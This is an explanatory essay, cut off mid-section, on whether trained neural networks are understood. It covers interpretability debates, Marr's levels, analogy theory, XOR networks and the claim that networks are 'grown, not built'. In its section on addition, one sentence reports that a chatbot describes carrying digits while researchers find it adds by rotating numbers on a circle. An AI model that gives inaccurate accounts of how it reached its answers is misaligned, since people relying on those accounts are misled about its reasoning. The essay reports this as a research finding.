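# Comparing neural networks to engines, turbulent flows and hash functions: what each comparison says about how well we understand them

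## What is known about a trained neural network, and what does it mean to understand one?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs through a very large number of simple arithmetic units. An automatic procedure called training uses examples to set the strengths of the connections between the units. Such networks recognise objects in photographs, play Go, translate between languages and run chatbots. Engineers can state every calculation a network performs, but experts disagree about whether anyone understands the network.

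People who disagree about how well we understand neural networks often argue by comparison. Some compare a network to a combustion engine, which humans built and therefore understand. Others compare it to the steam engine in the decades before thermodynamics, to turbulent water, or to a cryptographic hash function (a short public recipe that turns any file into a scrambled-looking number of fixed length). How good such a comparison is depends partly on the facts about networks and partly on what the speaker means by "understand", which varies a lot.

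### Inside a network

The basic unit, the artificial neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. In symbols:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is another adjustable constant, and f is often a rule that replaces negative sums with zero. A single neuron computes nothing beyond this. For example, if a neuron has inputs 3 and 2, weights 0.5 and −1, and b = 0, the sum is −0.5, so the output is zero. If the second weight is −0.5 instead, the output is 0.5. A large positive weight makes an input count for more, and a negative weight makes it count against, or "inhibit", as the primer *Artificial Neural Networks for Beginners* puts it.

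Engineers arrange the units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. For example, a network can take in a photograph as a list of pixel brightnesses and output numbers that stand for "cat", "dog" and so on. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. A chatbot makes a forward pass to produce each word or piece of a word, adds it to the text, and runs again. According to Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, a typical model has millions of weights and the largest have trillions.

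Training starts from weights that are more or less random. The training program runs the network on an example, a formula L scores the error, and calculus gives, for every weight, the direction of change that would make the error smaller. Each weight then moves a little way in that direction:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is a small step size. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. For a chatbot the main task is to predict the next piece of existing text, with further rounds of training on top. Once training ends, developers normally leave the weights alone, and the network that the public uses is that fixed set of numbers plus the code that multiplies and adds them.

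In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges distinguishes how a neural network is made from the network that results. People had to write down the arithmetic, the training procedure and the training task for the network to exist, but nobody wrote down the finished weights.

### A hundred lines of code and millions of numbers

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects. Students learn to read such code in an ordinary university course. The network stores what it has learned in millions of weights. Researchers can print out every weight and inspect every intermediate number in any forward pass, so in one sense they have a complete description. But Lillicrap and Kording still could not say how the network tells a cat from a dog, or how a Go-playing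 network chooses a move, "besides gesturing to a network's weights and elementary operations".

Their explanation depends on compressibility, meaning how short a description can get before it stops working. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules that does the same for Go. If someone listed the rules of good play in order of importance, the list would have a heavy tail, meaning that after any small number of rules, the rest would still contain a lot of information about how to play better. Writers of Go manuals have long tried to find a short set and have mostly failed. Networks that recognise photographs are also hard to compress. Experiments in shrinking networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, do not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and humans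 cannot interpret the shrunken versions either.

Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty to the world the network learns about. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns tend to hold them, and a famous song mentions red ones. These facts don't follow from any principle, so a system that knows them has to store them.

The claim that nobody in 2019 could say how the leading networks worked came from people in a position to know. The further suggestion that nobody may ever be able to, because the knowledge cannot be compressed, seems less well supported. A telephone directory can hardly be compressed, yet anyone can explain how to look up a number in it. A network might likewise hold many facts that cannot be compressed and still handle them by a procedure that a person could state. Lillicrap and Kording allow for this, saying explicitly that it may become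 possible to understand a network trained on ImageNet.

(The link between understanding and compression has defenders in philosophy too. On Daniel Wilkenfeld's account, which *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises, a person understands a thing better if they can generate more information about it from less that they have memorised.)

They also proposed a test. If a useful "intermediate language" for networks existed, programmers could use it to write a powerful network directly, without training. In 2019 nobody could do this. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a small case in which AI models did. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each wrote out the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout well. Two AI agents, working separately, then translated Astra's network back into ordinary Python.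 The agents had the network's weights, its architecture and the rules of the game, but could not run the network or simulate play. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions the researchers checked.

So a neural network can have an algorithm that fits into readable code, and an outsider can recover it from the weights alone. But the network that was easy to translate had been laid out according to a plan. The two networks that were written directly rather than trained used only 4% and 6% of their weights, with large values. A network that learned the same game by PPO, a common method of training by reward, used nearly all of its weights, with a median size of 0.08. Breakout, in which the player moves a bat to keep a ball in the air, is also probably closer in complexity to tic-tac-toe than to Go. Still, the experiment suggests that the difficulty of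 understanding a network comes less from its form than from the way training sets its weights.

### The quarrel in three sentences

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out from a network's internals which procedures it carries out. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who did early work in the field, gave the best-known statement of one side in 2024 when he said "we don't understand how neural networks work". If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* quotes him, and The Algorithmic Bridge adds that Neel Nanda, who leads a team in the field at Google DeepMind, "strongly seconded" the remark.

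By contrast, the computer scientist Robin K. Hill wrote in *Communications of the ACM* that "we know exactly how deep learning works". *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, 2026) says that people know the mechanism of these systems "because we designed and built them".

These claims mostly don't contradict each other. Nanda told Robert Wiblin that networks are "only kind of a black box", since researchers know exactly what happens mathematically but don't know what it means. Hill would readily accept the first half of that explanation. OpenAI says in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that it designs the rules of training, not the particular behaviours that emerge, and probably nobody on either side would deny this.

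Hill disagrees with the interpretability researchers about what they should expect to find. People say that they know a dog by its wet nose, ears and fur, but Hill points out that they may really go by its gait or the tilt of its head. Either way, she sees no reason why a network should have a unit for any feature that humans would pick out. She thinks the search for such units is misguided, and that its failure makes an ordinary number-cruncher look mysterious. Her claim about the insides of networks is empirical, and some evidence already counts against it, since researchers have found internal features that correspond to recognisable things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. But most of the disagreement is about what "understand" means.

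### Seven things that "understand" can mean

At least seven different abilities go under the name, and a person can have one of them without the next.

| Sense | What someone who has it can do | A familiar device | What they may still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the rules | State every elementary operation that the system performs | A Rubik's cube: every move turns one layer | Any idea how to solve it |
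| Knowing the parts | Say what each component contributes to the whole | A pinball machine: flippers, bumpers, springs | Where the next ball will go |
| Knowing the algorithm | State the procedure, above the level of elementary operations, by which the system gets its result | A washing machine: fill, wash, drain, rinse, spin | What any component behind the panel does |
| General principle | State a law that covers a whole class of systems whatever their details | A refrigerator: run with its door open, any model warms a closed kitchen | Why this particular one rattles |
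| Prediction | Say what the system will do in a case without running it on that case | A traffic light on the daily drive to work | What sets the timing |
| Control | Change the system so that its behaviour changes as intended | A guitar string and its tuning peg | Why a tighter string sounds higher |
| Assurance | Have justified confidence that stated failures will not occur within a stated range of conditions | A household fuse, whose maker tests others of the same design to destruction | How the wire melts |

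We know all the rules a trained network follows. Anyone with the weights could work through the forward pass by hand, given enough time, but that would just be running the network slowly. A useful prediction gives the answer without running the network. Gyges fairly points out that reading the training code will not reveal what poem a chatbot will write about bees, though it is easy to predict that the poem will mention bees and be in the language of the request. Since a person may predict a network's general behavior well without being able to predict the details, calling networks "unpredictable" is not very informative without specifying the level of detail.

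Developers can also control a network's behavior without knowing how its parts work. For example, they can train a chatbot on polite conversation until it generally stops swearing, and they don't need to know which weights were responsible for the change. But they can't be sure it will never swear, because even if it never swore during testing, it may still do so in response to a prompt that nobody tried.

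A program written by hand is a useful comparison. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, also contained a great many numbers. According to If Anyone Builds It, its engineers could have said what every number meant and predicted with some confidence how changing it would affect the program's play. The same page puts everything interpretability has achieved at less than a thousandth of that, though it admits that the fraction is not a calculated one. The contrast seems right as a measure of how well we know the parts. But Deep Blue's builders did not have every kind of knowledge in the table. They could not, in general, predict the machine's next move without running it, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. So even a machine whose parts were this well understood fell short on one ordinary meaning of "understanding", and nobody concluded from this that it was a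 mystery.

### Marr's levels

David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three ways to describe any system that processes information: by the task it performs, by the algorithm and representations it uses, and by the physical implementation of that algorithm.

A simple chess program can be described at three levels. At the level of the task, it takes a position and picks a move that should help it win. At the level of the algorithm, it might try every legal sequence three moves deep, score the resulting positions by counting a knight as 3 points and a rook as 5, and choose the sequence with the best score. At the level of implementation, it is a series of machine instructions that switch transistors on and off.

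Suppose someone wants to beat a chess program. It would help to know that the program looks three moves ahead, because they could then set a trap that takes effect on the fourth. Knowing only that the program plays chess would not help, and a full record of the transistors would hardly help. A different program for the same task, on the same chip, might rely on a library of memorised positions, and an opponent would beat that one by playing something unusual early on.

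With a chess-playing network that learned from examples, people chose the task and built the implementation, but nobody chose the middle level, which is the method for finding good moves. The training examples reward good moves without specifying whether to find them by search, memory, piece-counting or some mixture. This explains most of what the two sides say about networks. Those who say that networks are understood are talking about the top and bottom levels, while Gao and Nanda are talking about the middle one. If Anyone Builds It makes a similar point with a car's differential, the set of gears that lets two wheels on an axle turn at different speeds. A lecture on quantum fields may be entirely true and still not give a useful answer to someone who asks how the differential works.

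Pillow (2024) thinks Marr's scheme has been less useful than people hoped, partly because Marr favoured the top level at the expense of the other two. *Three levels for large language model cognition* calls it useful for chatbots but "a leaky abstraction". The problem appears even in the chess program, whose source code, machine code and circuits are all supposed to belong to one bottom level. Networks may pose a worse problem, because training may have produced thousands of overlapping rules of thumb rather than a tidy procedure, and a description of "the algorithm" may then be nearly as long as the weights. Researchers can use Marr's scheme to decide where to look, but not to determine which of the two training produced.

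It also leaves out prediction, control and assurance, which are in the table too. These are things people can do, while the levels are for things to describe, such as rules, parts and algorithms. Someone may be able to predict, control or assure with a description from any level or, like the commuter at the traffic light, with almost no description.

### What philosophers have asked for

Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of opacity in 2009, and Buijsman and Durán apply it to machine learning. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The same network may therefore be more opaque to its users than to its makers, and less opaque next year than now. Humphreys's definition does not settle which elements of a network are relevant. If only the elementary operations count, an engineer with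 the weights can look up any of them. But Buijsman and Durán count the patterns in the data that the network relies on for its answers. This makes the process highly opaque, because there are too many weights for anyone to watch them change in training or to read off the patterns afterwards.

James Woodward sets a different requirement for an explanation, which is that it must let people answer what-if questions about how the outcome would have differed if something had been otherwise. Alison Hills includes a similar requirement in her account of understanding why something is so, which Beisbart describes in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*. One of the abilities she lists is drawing the right conclusion when the explaining facts are similar but not identical to the actual ones. The owner of a neural network can answer any single what-if question by changing an input or a weight and running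 the network again. They can do this easily and as often as they like, unlike people who study brains or economies. But they usually lack a general answer that covers cases nobody has run.

Henk de Regt's idea of intelligibility gets at exactly this. As Beisbart reports it, a theory is intelligible to people insofar as they can draw inferences from it without exact calculation. A cook who grasps why the lid of a boiling pan rattles can say that a lower flame will quieten it, and needs no equation. Applied to networks, de Regt's standard comes very near to prediction as the table has it, and by that standard the equations of a forward pass are barely intelligible at all. They yield everything to someone who calculates and almost nothing to someone who does not. (Beisbart's own question is whether networks help scientists to understand things like the weather, and not whether scientists understand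 networks, but the definitions carry over.)

None of this philosophy puts much trust in the feeling of understanding. Beisbart cites J. D. Trout's warning that this feeling has accompanied explanations which, by present standards, explain very little. The warning applies to both sides. Lillicrap and Kording appeal to the fact that nobody they know "feels" they grasp how trained networks work, but this is only suggestive. An engineer's familiarity with code they wrote is no better as evidence.

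### How an argument by analogy works, and how it fails

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) lays out the form of an argument by analogy. If a source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, then the target plausibly has that feature or one like it. For example, Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets may carry life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on their axes, and in several cases have moons.

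John Maynard Keynes named the parts of an analogy, and Mary Hesse, whose 1966 book shaped the later debate, arranged them in two columns. The positive analogy consists of the known likenesses, the negative analogy of the known differences, and the neutral analogy of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target, such as life in Reid's argument. The conclusion of an argument from analogy always comes from the neutral analogy.

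An argument from analogy can't be judged by counting likenesses and subtracting differences. Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical laws as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer from this formal match that congruent line segments do too.

Hesse therefore set three conditions. The source and target must share observable properties; in the source, those properties must be causally related to the feature that the argument carries over; and nobody can have shown that the target lacks something essential to the source. She illustrated the third condition with the theory of heat conduction, which physicists built on an analogy with fluid flow. In her view, the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. The Stanford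 Encyclopedia describes her conditions as on the right track but too strict. Mathematicians reason well by analogy without relying on observable properties, and what counts as essential depends on what the argument is meant to prove.

Paul Bartha's 2010 version drops the general inventory and starts from the conclusion. It requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the feature in question, which he calls the prior association. It also requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that breaks it. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, and one might ask whether the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To apply Bartha's method, one takes the proof for rectangles, lists what it uses, and checks whether each item is available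 in three dimensions, rather than asking how much boxes look like rectangles.

A poor analogy can misdirect research as well as lead to a bad guess. In the nineteenth century, some physicists treated atoms as if they were tuning forks and looked for harmonic patterns in the bright lines in the light from glowing gases. The analogy guided their research for many years, until quantum theory explained the lines in an entirely different way.

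A comparison meant to show that people do, or do not, understand neural networks can also fail because "understand" changes meaning between the two cases. If mechanics understand an engine in the sense of knowing what each part contributes, and engineers understand a network in the sense of knowing its rules, then an argument from one to the other shows only that the same word is used for both.

Lillicrap and Kording give an example from neuroscience. Many neuroscientists believe that a compact description of the brain's activity must exist at some level between single cells and whole behaviour, and they draw an analogy with physics. Nobody can list the state of every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure summarise those states well enough to predict and control the gas. These neuroscientists reason that the brain, which also has far too many parts to list, should have similar summary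 variables.

The likeness is real, but temperature works because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose all trace of their past, not because there are so many of them. An average over such atoms leaves out little that matters. Lillicrap and Kording reply that in the brain, each cell may be unique and may carry a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. In Bartha's terms, the prior association depends on interchangeable parts, which the target lacks. The weights of a trained network look more like brain cells than gas atoms in this respect, since training set each of them separately over a long history.

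This defeats the argument, but its conclusion may still be true. Coarse variables for brains or networks may exist for reasons unrelated to gases, and Lillicrap and Kording themselves accept that a simplified model of how the brain moves the eyes could predict eye movements well enough to be useful. They doubt that anything comparable will work for tasks like recognising objects, where the system needs knowledge as irregular as the world it came from.

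## Does building a neural network amount to understanding it?

People usually understand the machines they build, and people build neural networks. In May 2026, Guest and colleagues argued on this basis that it is a mistake to treat networks as mysterious. They call this mistake "mysterianism", a term from the philosophy of mind for the view that humans cannot understand the human mind. They consider it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to extend that view to an engineered system whose mechanism people already know.

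Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People designed and built neural networks, so they know the mechanism.
2. They also know what a network is for, and which mathematical function training asks it to approximate.
3. A single unit does much the same as a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that experts understand.
4. A network is many such units. More units do not add a new kind of thing, so anyone who understands one unit has a mechanistic understanding of the whole.
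5. What people do not understand is the data that training has stored in the network, which is a gap in their knowledge of the world and not of the machine.

### What the builders know

The builders certainly know a lot. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University describe the job briefly: fix the number of neurons, fix the function that each one applies, and "all" that's left is to find the weights. (The quotation marks around "all" are in the notes.)

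Whether this amounts to knowing the mechanism depends on what a mechanism is. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) uses Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition, in which a mechanism performs its function because of its parts, what those parts do, and how they are organised. A bicycle's parts, for example, include pedals, a chain and a back wheel. The pedals turn, the chain pulls, and their arrangement carries the rider's push to the road.

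The builders of a network know its units and the operation each unit performs, but they know less about its organisation. They decide which units feed which, often connecting every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. Engineers can train the same layout on photographs of birds or on X-rays and get two networks that do different jobs. Whatever organisation lets one of them tell a robin from a wren must therefore be in the weights, which nobody designed.

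Similarly, people can't always write down the function that a network approximates. They can for adding two numbers, but for identifying birds in photographs they have only a collection of photographs labeled with the right answers. "Map inputs to target outputs" is a true description of this task, but it doesn't specify what the network will do with a photograph outside the collection.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the wider problem the "Re-description Fallacy". People commit it when they redescribe a language model as matrix multiplication or next-word prediction and think this settles a question about what causes its behaviour. Gyges makes the same complaint about the phrase "just statistics", which he considers correct but misleading. He compares it to saying that rivers are just water, from which he can learn almost nothing about any given river.

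The disagreement sometimes affects how research is reviewed. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott describes submitting a manuscript on how language models use context to work out what words mean. One reviewer objected that people already know, more or less, how such models work, and saw no need to study the mechanisms further. The other reviewers liked the paper, and Trott doubts that the objection is common in his field.

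### From one unit to many

A logistic regression estimates the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a teacher wants to estimate a student's chance p of passing an exam from the number of hours x that the student has studied:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − μ)/s))

If μ = 10 and s = 2, a student who studies for 10 hours has an even chance, and one who studies for 14 hours has a chance of about 88%. Both constants have a plain meaning, since μ is the number of hours at which the chance is even and s sets how gradually the chance rises around that point. The formula is also an artificial neuron with one input, a weight of 0.5 and a constant b of −5. *Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Amsterdam, builds a network by putting several logistic regression units side by side on the same inputs and then adding more layers. So Guest and colleagues are right about the single unit.

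Understanding many units together is harder than understanding one. A staircase light with one switch at the top and another at the bottom can be wired so that it is on only when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this rule "exclusive or", or XOR. We can write 1 for "up" and "on", and 0 for "down" and "off".

No single unit can follow this rule. The weighted sums in the four cases are:

- both down: b
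- only the bottom switch up: w₁ + b
- only the top switch up: w₂ + b
- both up: w₁ + w₂ + b

The sums for the two cases where the light should be on add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the sums for the two cases where it should be off. In a logistic unit, or one that replaces negative sums with zero, the output never falls as the sum rises, so both "on" sums would have to be larger than both "off" sums for the unit to give the right outputs. But two larger numbers can't have the same total as two smaller ones, so no choice of weights works.

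Three units can do it, two "hidden" ones in the middle and one for the output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The unit h₁ equals the number of switches that are up. The unit h₂ is zero unless both are up, in which case the output unit subtracts it twice to cancel h₁.

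A few units together can do what no single unit can, and a person could know everything about logistic regression without knowing this was possible. Still, I don't think XOR refutes the argument by itself, because nothing about the network that computes it is mysterious.

Anyone who knows the rule for one unit and has the weights can work out in a minute or two what a small network does. As Guest and colleagues would expect, the network's new ability comes from how its units are arranged, not from a new kind of component. But someone still has to work out what that arrangement does, and knowing the rule for one unit is only the first step.

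A statistician could also predict the staircase light correctly with a single logistic regression by supplying the product x₁x₂ as an extra input. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is 1 when exactly one switch is up and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call such a product an interaction, and they have to think of including it. *Generalized linear neural network models* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, contrasts the older habit of specifying interactions with the current one of letting a large network "sort it out". A statistician who specifies the interaction already knows that the model contains it, while one who trains a network has to examine the network to find out.

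What they find may vary, because XOR has more than one solution. Here is another:

g₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
g₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
y = g₁ + g₂

This network also gives the right answer in all four cases, but it compares the switches instead of counting them. The two networks give different outputs if dimmers replace the switches and both are set to one half. In the counting network, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the light is fully on. In the comparing network, g₁ and g₂ are both 0, so the light is off.

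The two networks have the same task, training examples, kind of units and layout. A builder who knew only this could not tell whether the light would be on. In terms of Marr's levels, the builder knows the task and the arithmetic but not the algorithm in between. This is the main objection to the argument that building a network amounts to understanding it, and it applies to networks with three units as well as those with billions.

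Wegner (2025), in *The 'Black Box'*, draws a different conclusion from the fact that many sets of weights fit the same examples. He argues that the set found by training is arbitrary, because training could just as well have found another, and so we can learn nothing from its internal operations. The staircase light example supports his premise but not his conclusion. The electrician may have the counting network rather than the comparing one by accident, but still needs to know which it is before fitting dimmers.

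### What billions of weights change

The counting network has nine adjustable numbers, if one includes the constants. Its whole behaviour fits into three lines, where s stands for x₁ + x₂:

- if s is 0 or less, y = 0
- if s is between 0 and 1, y = s
- if s is more than 1, y = 2 − s

Each line corresponds to a different set of active hidden units: neither, only h₁, or both. A network with n hidden units of this kind can have up to 2ⁿ such sets, each with its own formula. Ten units allow 1,024 sets, and three hundred allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many of these sets never occur, but in a large network nobody can list the ones that do.

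Each unit in a large network follows the same rule as a unit in a small one. The small network was easy to understand because people could go through the cases one by one, but this method does not work for a large network. Understanding a large network requires a shorter description that covers many cases at once, and the rule for a single unit does not guarantee that such a description exists.

*How we solve problems we don't fully understand*, an essay on a University of Illinois website, contrasts machine learning with ordinary regression. Fitting a straight line means finding two numbers, m and b, in y = mx + b, and a person can then read off what they mean. Machine learning, according to the essay, instead gives people an "incomprehensibly-complicated function". That seems too pessimistic if it means that nobody could ever comprehend the function, but it fairly describes the situation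 when training ends. In August 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* still described interpreting networks with billions of parameters as an unsolved problem.

Physicists have argued over a similar step from one to many. In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", Philip Anderson accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that knowing them is enough to work out how large collections of particles behave. He thought physicists need new concepts at each new scale, and that finding them takes as much imagination as finding the fundamental laws did. For example, physicists had the basic equations for electrons by the late 1920s but could not explain superconductivity, the complete loss of electrical resistance in some very cold metals, until 1957.

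Statistical mechanics, the theory of how large numbers of particles behave together, supports Anderson too. A film of two pool balls colliding looks normal backwards, but a film of the opening break doesn't, because scattered balls never roll back into a neat triangle. The rules for a single collision are the same forwards and backwards in time, so they don't explain this difference on their own. It arises because there are vastly more scattered arrangements than neat ones. People had understood collisions for about two centuries before Ludwig Boltzmann and others worked this out.

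Both examples count against the principle that understanding one part means understanding many. They don't show that networks have undiscovered laws of their own, because a network's weights aren't interchangeable the way atoms or pool balls are.

### What networks can do and what trained ones do

Guest and colleagues also regard networks as elaborate statistical models that can provide only correlations. If they are right, there might not be much of an algorithm to find.

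The staircase light already makes trouble for this. If both switches are equally likely to be up or down, neither one has any correlation with the light. Whichever way the bottom switch is set, the light is on half the time. Three units still get it right every time, because they respond to the combination. (Someone could call this a correlation between the light and the pair of switches, but then almost any rule would count as a correlation.)

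Computer scientists object more generally that networks are Turing complete. A system is Turing complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any procedure that any computer can. A single forward pass does not qualify, since it always takes the same number of steps, but a chatbot gets the necessary loop by taking its own output as input before it produces the next word. By the related universal approximation theorem, a single pass through a network with enough hidden units can match any continuous function as closely as desired over a limited range of inputs.

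These results refute the claim that networks can only correlate, but they don't show what any trained network does. Similarly, knowing that a piano can play any piece written for the piano doesn't help predict what a particular child will play on it. Wegner adds that almost any rich enough class of functions can approximate any other function in the same way, so the theorem does not make networks special. Nobody has shown whether training can find every algorithm that a network could run, or whether it tends to produce simple statistical rules of thumb.

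So Turing completeness supports the critics of Guest and colleagues less than it first seems. But the question it leaves open is also awkward for Guest and colleagues. If experts don't know whether a trained network follows a general procedure or relies on a huge collection of correlations, they don't understand something important about it. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) described the range of algorithms that networks could implement as vast and largely unexplored. It also warned that researchers who test their methods only on simple, hand-picked cases may end up with ones that find only what the researchers already expected.

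Gyges gives the example of addition. Text from the internet contains sums such as 73 + 37 = 110, so a network that predicts text well has to get them right, and there are far too many possible sums to memorise. Researchers' best account is that some language models turn each number into a position on a circle or a helix, then add by rotating, much as moving a clock's hour hand five hours on from nine brings it to two. No engineer chose this method. A chatbot asked how it got the answer will say that it carried the digits in the normal way, but that is not what researchers see inside it.

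According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers have found that models sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same task, in ways that seem arbitrary. *Artifacts and levels of abstraction* argues that explaining the brain at distinct levels rests on a comparison with things that people engineer. A washing machine has a separate level for the procedure because its designer picks a sequence of steps and then picks parts to carry it out. A trained network isn't designed this way, which is a reason to be careful about expecting to find a clean algorithm in it. The work on addition suggests that training sometimes produces a procedure that a person can state, but not that it always does.

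### The comparison with databases

Guest and colleagues think the data inside a network is what remains unknown about it. They compare a network to a library that has put its paper documents into a searchable database. A scholar who uses it wants to understand the documents, and has no reason to find the paper or the query language mysterious. Guest and colleagues also attribute recent progress to data, saying that "more data is what changed", from nine thousand data points in 1988 to 14 million in ImageNet by 2018, and to nearly everything on the internet by 2025.

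This is partly right. A chatbot that can name the capital of Mongolia learned the fact from its training text, and pointing to that text is a reasonable way to explain its answer. Much of what a large network contains can probably be explained in the same way.

A plain database returns what someone put into it. Suppose a railway website stores the times of all direct trains. If a passenger asks about two towns with no direct train between them, the website combines two trains into a journey that isn't in any row of the database. Whether the passenger makes the connection depends on a rule about how many minutes to allow for changing platforms, and that rule can't be found by studying the timetable. A programmer wrote the website's rule and can look it up, whereas in a neural network, training produced whatever does the same job.

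The two staircase networks are an even simpler case. Both were fitted to the four rows of the XOR table and reproduce them perfectly, but they give different outputs for the dimmers. This difference can't come from the data, which were the same for both.

Guest and colleagues concede more than they seem to when they say that networks may compress their data instead of just storing it, because the same data can be compressed in many ways. A chess network could keep whole positions, or reduce each position to a count of the pieces. The count takes up far less space and also gives an answer for positions that weren't in the training data, though often a worse one than a strong player would give. Finding out which method a network uses means finding out its algorithm. So people who don't know how a network has compressed its data lack some knowledge of the machine as well as of the world.

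### Why people say otherwise

Guest and colleagues think experts do understand neural networks, and they try to explain why so many experts deny it. They argue that "understanding" is not a technical term in these discussions, and that people have co-opted the word to sell artificial intelligence by making it seem mysterious. They add that every computational system, "from pendulums to databases", does things that people can't predict or control, and that experts still grasp the computational properties of all these systems, including networks.

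They are right that unpredictability proves little and that companies can gain from an air of mystery. But a commercial motive for a claim doesn't make the claim false. Companies could also have a motive to claim that they understand networks, since one that wants to sell a network to a hospital would much rather say it knows how the product works. And if "understanding" is not a technical term, people who say they don't understand networks can't be misusing one. They may be using the word in its ordinary sense, to mean that they can't explain how a network gets its answers.

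The error theory works better against people who infer from "nobody knows how networks work" that networks may be conscious, or that they share something with the human mind that science can't reach. Neither conclusion follows. For most of the twentieth century nobody knew how aspirin relieved pain, but that was not evidence that aspirin was conscious. Rejecting the inference gives no reason to reject its modest premise that nobody knows how networks work.

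### "Grown, not built"

People who think neural networks are poorly understood often say that engineers grow them instead of building them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes networks as "grown" and says that researchers typically don't know how their models perform a task because they didn't design them. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine that a gardener can plant, water and weed a tomato without knowing how the plant works. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research led to today's networks, said in a 2023 television interview that designing the learning algorithm was a bit like designing the principle of evolution.

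This conflicts much less than it seems to with Guest and colleagues' statement that "we designed and built them". Gyges distinguishes between how a network is made and the network that results, and "them" could refer to either.

| Ingredient | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|
| The arithmetic of each unit | Engineers |
| The number of units and their connections | Engineers |
| The training objective and the rule for changing weights | Engineers |
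| The training data | Engineers select it, but for a chatbot other people wrote most of it |
| The starting weights | A random-number generator, which engineers set going |
| The final weights | The training procedure, working on all of the above |
| What each unit responds to, and the procedures that result | Nobody chooses these directly; they follow from the final weights |

Trott makes a similar distinction. He imagines a machine of cogs and levers that engineers adjust until it gives off the right patterns of exhaust fumes. To their surprise, the machine can now also drive. They know every cog and how they adjusted the machine, but not why it drives or which cogs make it turn. He thinks language models are similar because engineers train them to predict words and find that they have also picked up other abilities.

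Trott has mixed feelings about the "grown" metaphor, mainly because it leaves unclear what people fail to understand, or why. It also makes networks sound more like plants than they are. Engineers wrote every rule by which a network develops and can stop the process at any step to read all the numbers, whereas a gardener didn't invent the chemistry of tomatoes and can't see most of it happening. A tomato seed also contains a genetic plan that makes it a tomato, while the random weights at the start of training contain almost no information about the task. The metaphor correctly implies that people didn't choose the final weights, but it is misleading about how much they can observe.

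*LLMs are weird, man*, a post on a blog about complex systems, goes further and claims that people have never before engineered something they so fundamentally failed to understand. Engineers had to study the properties of transistors after inventing them, but the post treats that as ordinary research, unlike having to reverse-engineer one's own product. The post's example is that nobody can say how Anthropic's chatbot Claude represents the concept of two, although a programmer can say exactly how a computer stores the number.

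The historical claim is probably too strong, because people can make a thing, know what it consists of and use it successfully for decades without knowing how it works. Chemists at Bayer were making aspirin by the end of the 1890s and came to know its structure atom by atom, but John Vane did not work out how it relieves pain until 1971. The comparison with neural networks is limited, though, because the chemists mostly lacked a fact about the human body, which they had not made and could not easily look inside, whereas engineers who want to know how a network gets its answers already have all the numbers involved.

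## What does someone who understands a combustion engine know, and is there a counterpart for networks?

Unlike the first makers of aspirin, the makers of petrol engines can explain how their product works. They can also take it apart and mend it. Engineers know some physical principles and what each part is for, but they rely on measurement for much of the rest.

### Four strokes and a formula

In a petrol engine, a piston slides up and down inside a cylinder. A rod joins the piston to a crankshaft, which turns this movement into rotation. Most car engines repeat a cycle of four strokes:

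1. Intake: the piston moves down, and air and fuel flow in through an open valve.
2. Compression: the valves close, and the piston moves up and squeezes the mixture.
3. Power: a spark lights the mixture when the piston is near the top, and the hot gas pushes the piston down.
4. Exhaust: another valve opens, and the piston moves up and pushes the burnt gas out.

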